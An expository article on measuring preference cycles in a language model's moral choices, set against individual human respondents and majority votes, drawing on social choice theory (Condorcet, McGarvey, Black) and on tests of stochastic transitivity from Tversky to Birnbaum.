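# Comparing one language model's moral preference cycles with individual people or with a majority

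## One model and two human baselines

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise preferences that leads back to its starting point, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single ranking of the three options fits those preferences. Psychologists and economists have looked for such cycles in people for decades, and researchers now also report them in large language models, including on moral questions such as whom to save in an accident.

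In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. They took pairs of characters from the Moral Machine, an experiment about what a self-driving car should do when a collision is unavoidable, and asked the model which of the two should be sacrificed. They asked each question many times, in separate prompts. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. A respondent with a single ranking would then sacrifice the athlete rather than the old woman, but the model strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

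A model's preference cycles can be compared with those of individuals, each with their own set of answers, or with those of the majority, which picks the more popular option from each pair. Individuals and the majority can differ in whether their preferences form cycles, even within one experiment. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) asked participants in London which of two groups of patients the health service should treat. Programme A treated 48 people and raised the well-being of each by 0.05, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Programme B treated 27 people with a gain of 0.09 each, and programme C treated 19 with a gain of 0.13 each. Participants faced every pair three times, and the researchers counted the option a person chose at least twice as that person's preference.

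Of the 79 participants in the analysis, 59.5% never made an intransitive set of choices. Yet the majority preferences formed a cycle, with 58.2% preferring A to B, 54.4% preferring B to C, and 58.2% preferring C to A. Anyone judging whether a model's moral cycles are unusual by human standards therefore has to specify whether they are comparing it with individuals or with the majority.

### Defining and counting cycles

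In a pairwise choice, the respondent must pick one of two options and cannot declare a tie. Transitivity requires that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, state it for "a person, group, or society", and the same definition works for a language model. Transitivity concerns only the pattern of answers, so a respondent can satisfy it perfectly while holding appalling moral views.

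The individual cycle rate is the share of option triples on which one respondent's choices form a cycle. Five options contain ten triples, so a person with one cyclic triple has a rate of 10%. The share of people who cycle at least once is a different measure, and it was 40.5% in the London experiment. That share tends to rise as researchers add options, because each new triple is another chance for a cycle, and it can be high even when every person in the group has a low cycle rate.

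The majority relation records, for each pair of options, which one more than half of a group chooses. A majority cycle is a cycle in that relation. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a majority cycle can arise even when no member of the group has cyclic preferences.

Both levels involve a third quantity, the choice probability, which is the probability that a respondent, or a randomly drawn member of a group, picks one option over another. Psychologists have long used one symbol for both. L. L. Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) treats the proportion of judgements in favour of A as the same quantity whether one subject judges the pair repeatedly or each member of a group judges it once. A figure of 0.6 may therefore describe either one person who picks A six times out of ten or ten people of whom six always pick A.

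Counting cycles does not require going through the triples one at a time. The usual method goes back to the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, who called a cyclic triple a circular triad. Suppose a respondent, or a majority, has chosen between every pair of n options, and option i has won s_i of its comparisons. The number of cyclic triples is then

C(n,3) − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

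where C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triples. The reasoning is short. In a cyclic triple each option wins once. In every other triple exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with s_i wins beats s_i(s_i − 1)/2 different pairs of rivals, so it heads that many transitive triples. Adding these up over all options gives the number of transitive triples, and the remaining triples must be cycles.

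The London experiment also had a programme D, which treated 15 people with a gain of 0.17 each. In the majority relation on the four programmes, A beats only B, B beats only C, C beats A and D, and D beats A and B. The win counts are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Subtracting this from the four triples leaves two cyclic ones, A, B, C and B, C, D. Voorhoeve and colleagues count three cycles in the same votes because they include the longer loop from A through B, C and D back to A. Counting only triples is enough to detect intransitivity. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) note in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* that every longer cycle contains a cyclic triple, so a set of choices with no cyclic triples always fits some ranking.

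A cycle rate is hard to interpret without knowing what rate random answers would produce. There are eight ways to answer the three pairs in a triple, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. A respondent who flips a fair coin for every pair therefore cycles on a quarter of triples on average, however many options there are. Kendall and Babington Smith also worked out the maximum possible number of cyclic triples, which gives a second reference point.

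| Options | Triples | Most cyclic triples possible | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 5,200 | 4,900 |

With 50 options, the number of characters Chawla and colleagues used, at most about 26.5% of triples can be cyclic, and random guessing produces nearly that many. A rate of 20% is therefore most of the way to random. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency accounts for this by dividing the number of cyclic triples by the maximum possible and subtracting the result from 1. A coefficient of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that compare homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment.

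The coin-flip figure matters especially for moral choices, where two options may seem equally good or equally bad. A person or model forced to choose between them picks arbitrarily, and several arbitrary picks can form a cycle even when the underlying preferences are not cyclic. Chawla and colleagues observe that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical comparisons, or say that they are choosing at random.

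Another weakness of the count is that two respondents can depart from a ranking the same number of times and still have different cycle rates. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with options numbered 0 to 101. Someone who always prefers the higher number, except for choosing 0 over 2, has one cycle, while someone whose only exception is choosing 0 over 101 has a hundred. With five options, reversing only the choice between the top and bottom of a ranking makes three of the ten triples cyclic, and reversing only a choice between neighbours makes none cyclic.

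### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked to choose between A and B might give probability 0.6 to the token "A" and 0.4 to the token "B". The user sees only the letter drawn, and another user who sends exactly the same question in a new conversation may see the other letter.

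A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a temperature below one favours the likeliest tokens even more strongly, a temperature above one makes the probabilities more even, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest token. In the example, the 0.6 probability of "A" rises to about 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.98 at 0.1. Pokharel and colleagues sampled at 0.1, while Chawla and colleagues used each model's default. The same model's answers can therefore barely vary in one experiment and vary much more in another.

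Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The random draw that decides the answer may then come early, in a sentence about the old woman's frailty or the executive's dependants, and the final letter may be nearly certain by the time the model reaches it. The choice probability is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. Researchers estimate it by asking the question many times and counting the answers.

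Researchers usually present each pair to the model in a new conversation, so that no answer can influence another. They then count the answers and take the most frequent one for each pair as the model's most probable answer. Wording and order can also affect the result, so Chawla and colleagues presented every pair to their models in four wordings and in both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

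A single pass through three pairs gives little evidence of whether a model's most probable answers form a cycle. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.6 each. Its most probable answers form a cycle, and one pass shows a cycle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Suppose another model picks A over B, B over C, and A over C with probability 0.6 each. Its most probable answers fit the ranking A, B, C, but one pass still shows a cycle 24% of the time. A hundred samples per pair would usually distinguish the two models, because they differ on the third pair by 20 percentage points and the standard error of each estimate is about five.

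Human studies can rarely collect that much data. *LLM Human Response Alignment* notes that cost limits researchers to a few observations per person, while they can query a model again at negligible cost. People also remember their earlier answers, so the London experimenters spaced out their three repetitions, with about fifteen other choices in between. A model in a fresh conversation needs no such precaution. Human studies therefore often have a few answers from each of many people, while model studies have many answers from one model.

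### The case for each baseline

According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025), one early use of language models in economics is to stand in for human subjects in experiments. A model in that role can be understood as one agent, whose typical answer is the model's most common answer, or as a population, from which each answer is a random draw. The two interpretations suggest different baselines for cycles.

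If the model is one respondent, its cycle rate should be compared with the rate for individual people. It answers the same questionnaire as each person, and nobody would excuse a person's contradictory moral choices because a majority vote might produce the same contradictions. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) explicitly treats each model as "equivalent to a subject" and compares the stability of its test answers with that of a human control group.

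If the model represents a population, its most probable answers should be compared with the majority's preferences. The model learned from text by a very large number of people, and taking the most common of many sampled answers is the same arithmetic as counting votes. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do, so a cycle in the model's answers might accurately reflect how a divided public chooses.

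With the London data, comparing a model with the majority can give a very different result from comparing it with individuals. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would agree with the majority on all three pairs, but three in five participants never produced a cycle of this kind.

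## How transitive people produce a cyclic majority

Condorcet's example involves only three people. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent. They then vote on the options two at a time.

| Preference | First person (ABC) | Second person (BCA) | Third person (CAB) | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
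| B over C | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
| C over A | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. But a different pair of people forms the majority each time. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Nobody belongs to all three majorities, so nobody has cyclic preferences.

Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, so a transitive person can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. The three majorities in a group of transitive people can therefore average at most two-thirds, and Condorcet's three people reach that limit. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, note that a similar limit holds for any number of options. If transitive people have a cyclic majority relation, at least one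 of their majorities is no larger than two-thirds.

Conversely, a group's majority preferences can be transitive even when one member's are cyclic. Suppose two people rank the options A, B, C, while a third prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group unanimously prefers A to B and B to C, and it prefers A to C by two votes to one, so the majority ranks the options A, B, C.

With more options, every person in a group can have cyclic preferences while the majority's preferences stay transitive. Suppose there are five options, A to E, and three people who always choose the earlier letter, with one exception each. The first chooses C over A, the second D over B, and the third E over C. The first person's exception creates a cycle of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each person has one such cycle among the ten possible triples, a cycle rate of 10%. The other two people outvote each exception,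 so the majority always prefers the earlier letter.

Researchers therefore can't tell from a majority cycle, or from the absence of one, whether individuals' preferences cycle, so they have to measure individual and majority preferences separately.

### McGarvey's theorem

Condorcet's example is a single cycle on three options. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that, for any choice of a winner from each pair of options, some group of people with transitive rankings would choose exactly those winners by majority vote.

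The proof works by constructing the group. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) describes the method with four options. To make A beat B, the method adds two voters, one who ranks the options A, B, C, D and another who ranks them D, C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Adding two such voters for each pair gives the chosen winner of each pair a lead of exactly two votes, and takes n(n − 1) voters for n options. For the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, the method produces six voters, two with the same ranking as each of Condorcet's three people.

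The theorem undermines the defence that a model's cyclic answers match the majority preferences of some population, because such a population always exists. For the 50 characters in the experiment by Chawla and colleagues, 2,450 people with consistent rankings could reproduce any set of most probable answers, even one generated by flipping a coin for each of the 1,225 pairs. No pattern of wins alone can refute the defence, so it has content only if it names a particular population whose votes researchers can check.

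The sizes of the majorities provide a stronger test. If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A 90% of the time each, no group of transitive people could produce those percentages, because they average more than two-thirds. The test requires percentages because leads measured in votes are almost as unconstrained as wins. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) cites a 1987 theorem by Debord that any set of leads can come from some group of transitive voters, provided the leads are all odd or all even.

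Small groups can produce fewer patterns of majority wins than large ones. Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options but not every pattern on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) proves that five voters can produce every pattern on up to twelve options and gives patterns on 22 options that they cannot. A pattern of wins can therefore rule out a panel of five people as its source, but not a population of unspecified size.

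### How likely a majority cycle is

The usual starting assumption, which social choice theorists call the impartial culture, is that every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only if the voters hold Condorcet's three rankings, one each, or the three reversed rankings, one each. Each set can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

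For very large groups the probability is about 8.8%, a figure that Georges-Théodule Guilbaud first computed in 1952. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives a short route to it. Let x be +1 if the majority prefers A to B and −1 if it prefers B to A. Define y in the same way for B against C, and z for C against A. The majority relation is a cycle when x, y and z are all equal. The expression

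(1 + xy + yz + zx)/4

equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so its average value is the probability of a cycle. If the three results were independent coin flips, the products would average zero and the probability would be a quarter. But each voter has a ranking, and a voter who prefers A to B is less likely than not to prefer B to C. For a single voter the corresponding product averages −1/3. In a very large group, the central limit theorem turns this into an average of (2/π) arcsin(−1/3), or about −0.216, for the majority results. The probability of a cycle is then (1 − 3 × 0.216)/4, or about 8.8%.

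Even when voters' rankings are random, the majority cycles on about a third as many triples as a respondent who flips a coin for every pair. The expected share of cyclic triples stays at 8.8% however many options there are, because a random ranking of all the options also ranks any three of them randomly. With 50 options, that is about 1,700 of the 19,600 triples.

The chance of at least one cycle rises with the number of options. Based on Harrison-Trainor's table, the probability that no option beats all the others, with very many voters, is 8.8% for three options, 25% for five and 49% for ten. The probability of a cycle is higher still, because a cycle can also occur among the options below an overall winner. In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Sauermann (2022) studied fixed numbers of voters and found that with three voters, the probability of an overall winner shrinks in proportion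 to one over the square root of the number of options.

These figures depend on how voters' rankings are assumed to be distributed. Another common assumption is that every possible division of the population among the six rankings is equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the probability of a cycle in a very large group as 1/16, or about 6.3%, under this assumption.

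The same mathematics applies to the people who compare language models' responses during training. Developers often use their judgements to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score and so cannot represent a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if at least three annotators rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle is no less than

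1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They do not give values for the constants, so the bound does not yield a probability for, say, ten responses. It also concerns whether any cycle exists, and a single cyclic triple among thousands is enough.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for annotators who tend to agree. In this version, each response has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The constants now depend on the number of annotators and the range of the weights. The probability that an annotator ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If the weights all differ, a majority of the population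 prefers the response with the larger weight in every pair, so the population has no majority cycle. The cycles in this version of the theorem arise because a fixed panel of annotators is only a sample, and because when many responses have weights in a limited range, many of those weights must be nearly equal.

### Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles are impossible if people's preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be arranged in one order, such as from left to right, in which each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it on either side.

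Call three such options left, middle and right. Nobody ranks the middle option last, because each person's favourite is either the middle option or one next to it. Anyone who prefers left to middle therefore ranks them left, middle, right. So if a majority prefers left to middle, a majority also prefers left to right, which rules out a cycle in which majorities prefer left to middle, middle to right, and right to left. Likewise, if a majority prefers right to middle, a majority also prefers right to left, which rules out the reverse cycle.

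In Condorcet's example each option is last in somebody's ranking, so no option can serve as the middle one. The treatment programmes in the London experiment fall on a natural line, from many small gains to a few large ones. The majority's preferences still formed a cycle, so at least some participants did not have single-peaked rankings along that line.

A population can avoid cycles without being perfectly single-peaked. Almost every possible ranking turns up in large surveys, so whether a cycle occurs depends on how common each ranking is. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, give the example of three parties in the 2017 Dutch election. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences and fewer than 20% ranked the centrist party D66 last among the three, which was enough for D66 to beat both of the others head-to-head.

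### Cycles in real votes

Researchers long disputed whether majority cycles matter outside theory. Deemen (2014) reviewed the evidence in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and concluded that the question was still unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella have since examined surveys from 253 elections (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential) in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings. This method rules out individual cycles, because giving each option a number always produces a ranking, possibly with ties.

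They found one election in which a cycle left no overall winner, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, and even that cycle was fragile. To see how much their results depended on who happened to take part in each survey, they drew 10,000 random samples from its respondents. In Peru, 73.9% of these samples had transitive majority preferences. When they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared from all 10,000 samples.

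Four other elections had a cycle below an overall winner. In total, five of the 8,099 triples in the data were cyclic, or 0.06%. If all rankings were equally likely, the rate would be more than a hundred times higher.

A cycle occurred in a vote in the Swiss canton of Bern on 28 November 2004, on three ways of raising state employees' pay. The existing system gave everyone an automatic yearly increase. The cantonal parliament proposed increases based entirely on performance, and a referendum committee proposed a compromise that was half automatic and half performance-based. Voters compared each pair separately. *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* (Bochsler, 2009) reports that 51.6% preferred parliament's proposal to the existing system, 50.6% preferred the existing system to the compromise, and 51.1% preferred the compromise to parliament's proposal. Parliament's proposal became law because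 it was the only reform to beat the existing system.

Voters answered three separate questions, so some may have given cyclic answers themselves, and the canton did not publish the individual ballots needed to check. Bochsler argues that confused voters would probably have cycled in both directions and largely cancelled each other out. He also found that the local majority was transitive in 354 of the 389 municipalities, which together had 89% of the electorate, yet the combined votes of those 354 formed the same cycle as the whole canton's. Transitive groups can therefore combine into a cyclic one, but this does not establish that the individual voters were transitive, since some people in a group with a transitive majority may still have cyclic preferences.

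The Bern cycle may not have reflected voters' sincere preferences, either. The three options lie on a line with the compromise in the middle, so sincere preferences should have been close to single-peaked. But the right-wing parties, which favoured parliament's proposal, advised their supporters to rank the compromise last. Bochsler thinks this advice was probably strategic, because parliament's proposal could win only if the compromise lost to the existing system. People answering a survey about moral dilemmas have no comparable reason to misstate their preferences.

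The rate of 0.06% for elections is a poor guide to how often majorities cycle on moral questions. Voters know roughly where parties stand from left to right, and Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position. An athlete, an executive and an old woman have no such familiar order. They differ in age, sex, occupation and fitness, and people may disagree about which of these matters. Researchers can find the rate for moral choices only by asking people to make the same choices.

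### False cycles from close votes and small samples

A sample can show a majority cycle that does not exist in the population. If the population is evenly split on a pair, a sample with an odd number of people will still favor one option by chance. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) point out in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* that when all rankings are equally likely, the population is exactly tied on every pair. A sample of odd size cannot show those ties, however large it is. The 8.8% figure is therefore the rate at which large samples from a completely tied population form a cycle by chance.

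The rate can be higher still if a study puts each pair to different people. No individual's ranking then links the three results, so a tied population produces a false cycle a quarter of the time. Close results have a similar effect even when the same people vote on every pair. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) considers elections in which voters have random rankings and every pairwise vote is nearly tied. With three options, about a quarter of these elections produce cycles, the same share as if a coin flip decided each pair.

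Close votes are much less likely to produce cycles when voters judge the options along a shared dimension. In the Dutch survey, 376 respondents preferred the conservative VVD to the left-wing GroenLinks and 368 preferred the reverse, while D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327. Because D66 also beat GroenLinks, a cycle would require both of these narrow results to reverse. The only strict ranking that favors both reversals is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, which puts the centrist party last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents held it. Barbaro and Kurella conclude that the chance of drawing a sample with enough more of these respondents, and few enough others, to produce a cycle is practically zero.

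Small samples from real electorates sometimes produce false cycles, but they more often produce the wrong ranking. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman drew repeated random samples from American, German and French election surveys. For the American presidential election of 1996, about 3% of five-person samples had intransitive majority preferences, while 68% had transitive preferences that differed from those of the full survey. With 50 people, almost no samples were intransitive, but about one in five still did not match the full survey's ranking. In a closely divided German survey from 1976, even samples of 2,000 people gave the wrong overall winner about 19% of the time.

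Anyone comparing a model with a human majority therefore needs to know how easily each majority could be reversed. In the London experiment, 43 people preferred B to C and 36 preferred C to B. If four of the 43 had chosen C instead, the majority would have reversed and the cycle through A, B and C would have disappeared.

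## Telling a cyclic preference from a changing one

People often change their answer when they face the same choice again. Researchers therefore ask each question several times and take the more common answer as the person's preference, as the London experimenters did with their three repetitions. This is a majority vote among one person's answers, so Condorcet's paradox can occur within a single person. If someone's ranking changes between occasions, their most common answers can form a cycle even if they never had a cyclic preference.

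Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a student who regularly lets his adviser choose between two meeting places. Out of 30 choices for each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She picks whichever place is nearer. She teaches next to the alumni centre on Mondays, next to the library on Wednesdays and across the street from the coffee shop on Fridays. Ranking the three places by distance from where she teaches on each day gives Condorcet's three rankings.

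A language model's most probable answers are also majorities over repeated samples. If these answers form a cycle, the model may have the same cyclic preferences every time, or it may answer from different rankings in different conversations.

### Three accounts of variable choices

Psychologists use three conditions to test explanations of variable choices. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Leaving exact ties aside, this is the same as requiring that the most common answers contain no cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. The triangle inequality limits the sum of the three rates around a possible cycle, in either direction:

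P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The simplest explanation is that a person has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, such as misreading an option or pressing the wrong button. If the error rate is below one-half for every pair, the person chooses the higher-ranked option in each pair most of the time, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. The other two conditions can fail if some pairs are more error-prone than others. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of someone who ranks three options A, B, C and errs 5% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but 25% of the time on A against C. This person chooses A over C 75% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity, and the triangle sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15.

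A second explanation is a mixture of orderings, in which the person makes no mistakes but may use a different ordering for each choice, as the adviser does when she moves between buildings. The triangle inequality then always holds, because each ordering, like that of a transitive voter, can contain at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. Both forms of stochastic transitivity can still fail, as they do for the adviser.

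The triangle inequality can also fail when choices look orderly. Another student's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. A mixture of rankings that matched the first two rates would have to favour the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, so no mixture could produce these choices.

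The third explanation is a truly cyclic preference with occasional mistakes. If the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and errs less than half the time on each pair, the most common answers form the cycle and both forms of stochastic transitivity fail. The triangle sum is 3 minus the total of the three error rates, so the triangle inequality fails only when that total is below 1.

| Explanation | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
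|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, same error rate for every pair | holds | holds | holds |
| One ranking, error rates differ by pair | holds | can fail | can fail |
| Mixture of orderings | can fail | can fail | holds |
| One cycle plus error | fails | fails | fails if the error rates total less than 1 |

Researchers use the term "random utility" for models with different implications. In the broad sense, the value a person places on each option can vary in any way from choice to choice, and the person picks whichever option has the higher value at the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that this model is equivalent to a mixture of orderings, so it implies the triangle inequality but neither form of stochastic transitivity.

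In its narrow sense, each option has a fixed score, and independent noise with the same distribution affects every score. This does imply strong stochastic transitivity, because the higher-scoring option wins more often as the gap between two scores widens. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two gaps. The weights that Liu and colleagues assign to responses work this way. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the weights are in the ratio 49:21:9, and A beats C 49/58 of the time, or about 84%. A respondent who violates strong stochastic transitivity therefore can't have fixed scores with this kind of noise, but may still have a mixture of orderings.

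Even when noise is independent, a person's more likely choices can form a cycle if the noise has a different distribution for each option. In *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) consider options whose scores a person draws afresh for every comparison. Option A scores 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, B scores 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, and C always scores 2. All three have an average score of 2, but A beats B with probability 5/9, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3.

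### When choice rates cannot separate the accounts

If a person uses each of Condorcet's three rankings a third of the time, each preference in the cycle has a rate of 2/3, and the triangle sum is exactly 2. If a person instead has a fixed cyclic preference and an error rate of e on every pair, the sum is

3(1 − e)

With an error rate e of 10%, the sum is 2.7, which no mixture of orderings can produce. At e = 1/3, the sum is 2, and all three rates equal the adviser's. Above one-third, the rates always fit a mixture that uses Condorcet's rankings for a share 2 − 3e of the choices and the three reversed rankings for the rest.

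The model in the earlier example picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.6 each. It could have a cyclic preference and a 40% error rate, or it could equally be using Condorcet's rankings 80% of the time and the reversed rankings 20% of the time. More samples would estimate the 60% more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

Counting cycles in single passes through the three pairs has the same limitation. Rubinstein and Segal prove that a person who draws a new ranking for every choice produces a cycle on at most one-third of passes, and that Condorcet's mixture reaches this maximum. Coin flips produce a cycle on a quarter of passes on average, so a respondent can exceed the coin-flip rate without having a cyclic preference. A respondent who has a fixed cyclic preference but errs on each choice with probability e produces a cycle, in one direction or the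 other, with probability (1 − e)³ + e³, which exceeds one-third only if e is below one-third.

With up to five options, some mixture of rankings can produce the choice rates whenever all the triangle inequalities hold. With six or more, the rates must also satisfy further conditions. Choice rates for a larger set, such as the 50 characters in the experiment by Chawla and colleagues, could therefore satisfy every triangle inequality even though no mixture of rankings could produce them.

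### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences in individuals comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps while the prize fell. In a later version with prizes updated for inflation, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning will pick the larger prize from each neighbouring pair. The same person may notice the larger difference in chance between the first and last gambles and prefer the smaller prize, which completes a cycle. According to *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), cycles can also arise without such a threshold, if people weigh the difference in one attribute against the difference in the other.

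Tversky began with 18 volunteers and selected eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a person chose it most of the time, and concluded that some participants had violated weak stochastic transitivity.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's statistical test was wrong. It used the usual chi-square distribution, which does not apply to data that fall just outside the region of choice rates that weak stochastic transitivity permits. With the correct distribution, only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

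Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether a mixture of orderings could explain the same data. The choice rates of six of the eight participants violated the triangle inequality, but only one participant's violation was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that violation may be due to chance, because Tversky had picked these participants for their apparent cycles.

They also examined 107 data sets that combined choices from different people. Twelve fell outside the bounds for a mixture of orderings, four of them significantly. A test at the 5% level is expected to produce up to about five such results by chance. These data sets help test whether a group of transitive people could have produced the choice rates, but they can't show how many individuals had cyclic preferences.

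To get better evidence on individuals, Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not screened for cycles, and added two new sets of gambles. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequality, in two of the three sets. The test detected 76.6% of violations in simulations with true choice rates drawn at random from outside the permitted region, so it would probably have detected large violations in other students if there had been any.

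The experiment also shows why a high cycle count can be misleading. Each student answered every pair in a set 20 times, which gave 200 triples per set, ten from each pass. Choosing at random would make about 50 of them cyclic. The student who significantly violated the triangle inequality had 29 cyclic triples in one set and 46 in another. Other students had as many as 55, but their choices were compatible with a mixture of orderings. Someone who chooses almost at random produces many cycles but picks each option in a pair about half the time, so the triangle sum is only about 1.5.

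In a companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the same three researchers recommend abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a test of whether an individual's preferences are transitive. They also object to attributing all variation in a person's choices to error, since someone who chooses each of two options about half the time would then have an error rate close to 50%. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* has since extended this kind of testing to moral choices.

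### Birnbaum's method

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that Tversky's evidence is weak, but thinks the triangle inequality has the same basic flaw as weak stochastic transitivity. Both use only the overall rate for each pair and ignore which answers occur together. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares two imaginary people who each judge three pairs 100 times.

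| | Always transitive | Always cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers over 100 passes | 33 fit ABC, 33 fit CAB, 34 fit BCA | 66 form one cycle, 34 form the reverse cycle |
| A over B | 66% | 66% |
| B over C | 67% | 66% |
| C over A | 67% | 66% |

The rates are almost identical and satisfy the triangle inequality in both cases. A person can satisfy all three conditions while having cyclic preferences most of the time. Suppose someone spends a third of the time with a cyclic preference, a third with the reverse cycle, and a third with the ranking A, B, C. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each two-thirds of the time.

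Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a short session, though they may differ between sessions. The experimenter asks each question twice in a session, well separated, and treats any change of answer as a mistake. If the error rate on a pair is e, and mistakes are independent, the person changes answer with probability

2e(1 − e)

because exactly one of the two answers must be wrong. An 18% rate of changed answers therefore implies an error rate of 10%.

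The researcher can then use whole patterns of answers to estimate how often each true preference occurs. Three pairs have eight possible answer patterns, two of which are cycles. Suppose a person truly ranks the options A, B, C and errs 10% of the time on each pair. The chance that they answer A over B, B over C, and C over A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%, in one pass and about 0.7% in both passes. Someone who truly has that cyclic preference and errs at the same rate would give it in both passes with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. The researcher fits a statistical model to the frequencies of all 64 combinations of answers across two passes, once with cyclic preferences allowed and once without, and compares the fit.

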